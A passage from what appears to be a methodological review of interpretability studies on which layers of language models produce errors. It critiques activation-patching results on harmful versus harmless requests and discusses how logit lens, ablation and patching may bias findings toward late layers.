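Some of the early readings may be chance matches. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can return common names, such as countries, from early states that contain little information. At the last token, the final answer first became readable at layer 10.1 on average for two-step questions, but at layer 4.2 for four-step ones. It would be odd for the answer to a harder question to appear sooner, but chance matches could produce this pattern if longer chains more often end in common names. The pattern remained after Liu and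 colleagues filtered out descriptions unrelated to the question. Counting how often Patchscopes names the answer to a different question would measure the rate of chance matches directly.

### Late effects on harmful requests

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, also place the origin of a failure in late layers. They paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones, such as tutorials on making a bomb and making a book, and tested six models with 16 to 36 layers. They copied states from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured:

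effect = distance from the harmless run before the patch − distance after it

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two runs' next-token probabilities. The effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. Among single blocks, late MLP blocks had the largest positive effects.

The procedure as described cannot produce this pattern, for the same reason as with Marín's null result on rejecting wrong answers. It replaces every state at a layer, so the patched run should match the harmless run whichever layer is patched, including the last, where the measured effect was negative. Here too, the likely explanation is a fault in the patching or in its description.

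The bomb request example also suggests a fault, because the most likely next token in the unpatched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was "calor", which begins neither a refusal nor a tutorial.

Even a correct version of this test would not measure harm directly. If a model refuses the bomb request, making its output resemble the answer to the book request may only remove the refusal. An effect in late layers would then show where the refusal arises, not where harmful content comes from.

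### How far the methods favour late layers

Several of these studies would probably have traced the errors to late layers even if some had begun early. The work on letters, false examples and parentheses relies on the logit lens, which tends to show errors later than they begin.

Biran and colleagues kept only questions for which the model knew both facts needed for the answer, which excludes most errors caused by failed early retrieval. This is sensible for studying how models combine facts, but it cannot show what share of all errors begin late.

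Ablation has a similar bias. Halawi and colleagues could zero the heads in almost half of GPT-J's layers with little harm to performance, which would hardly be possible at the start of the network. An early component that caused an error could therefore fail a specificity test that a late component would easily pass.

Patching results can be biased towards early or late layers, depending on which token is patched. For two-step questions, a late patch at the last token would nearly always succeed, because it copies in the finished answer. A more informative test would copy the early states at "Imagine" from a wording that the model answers correctly into one that it gets wrong.
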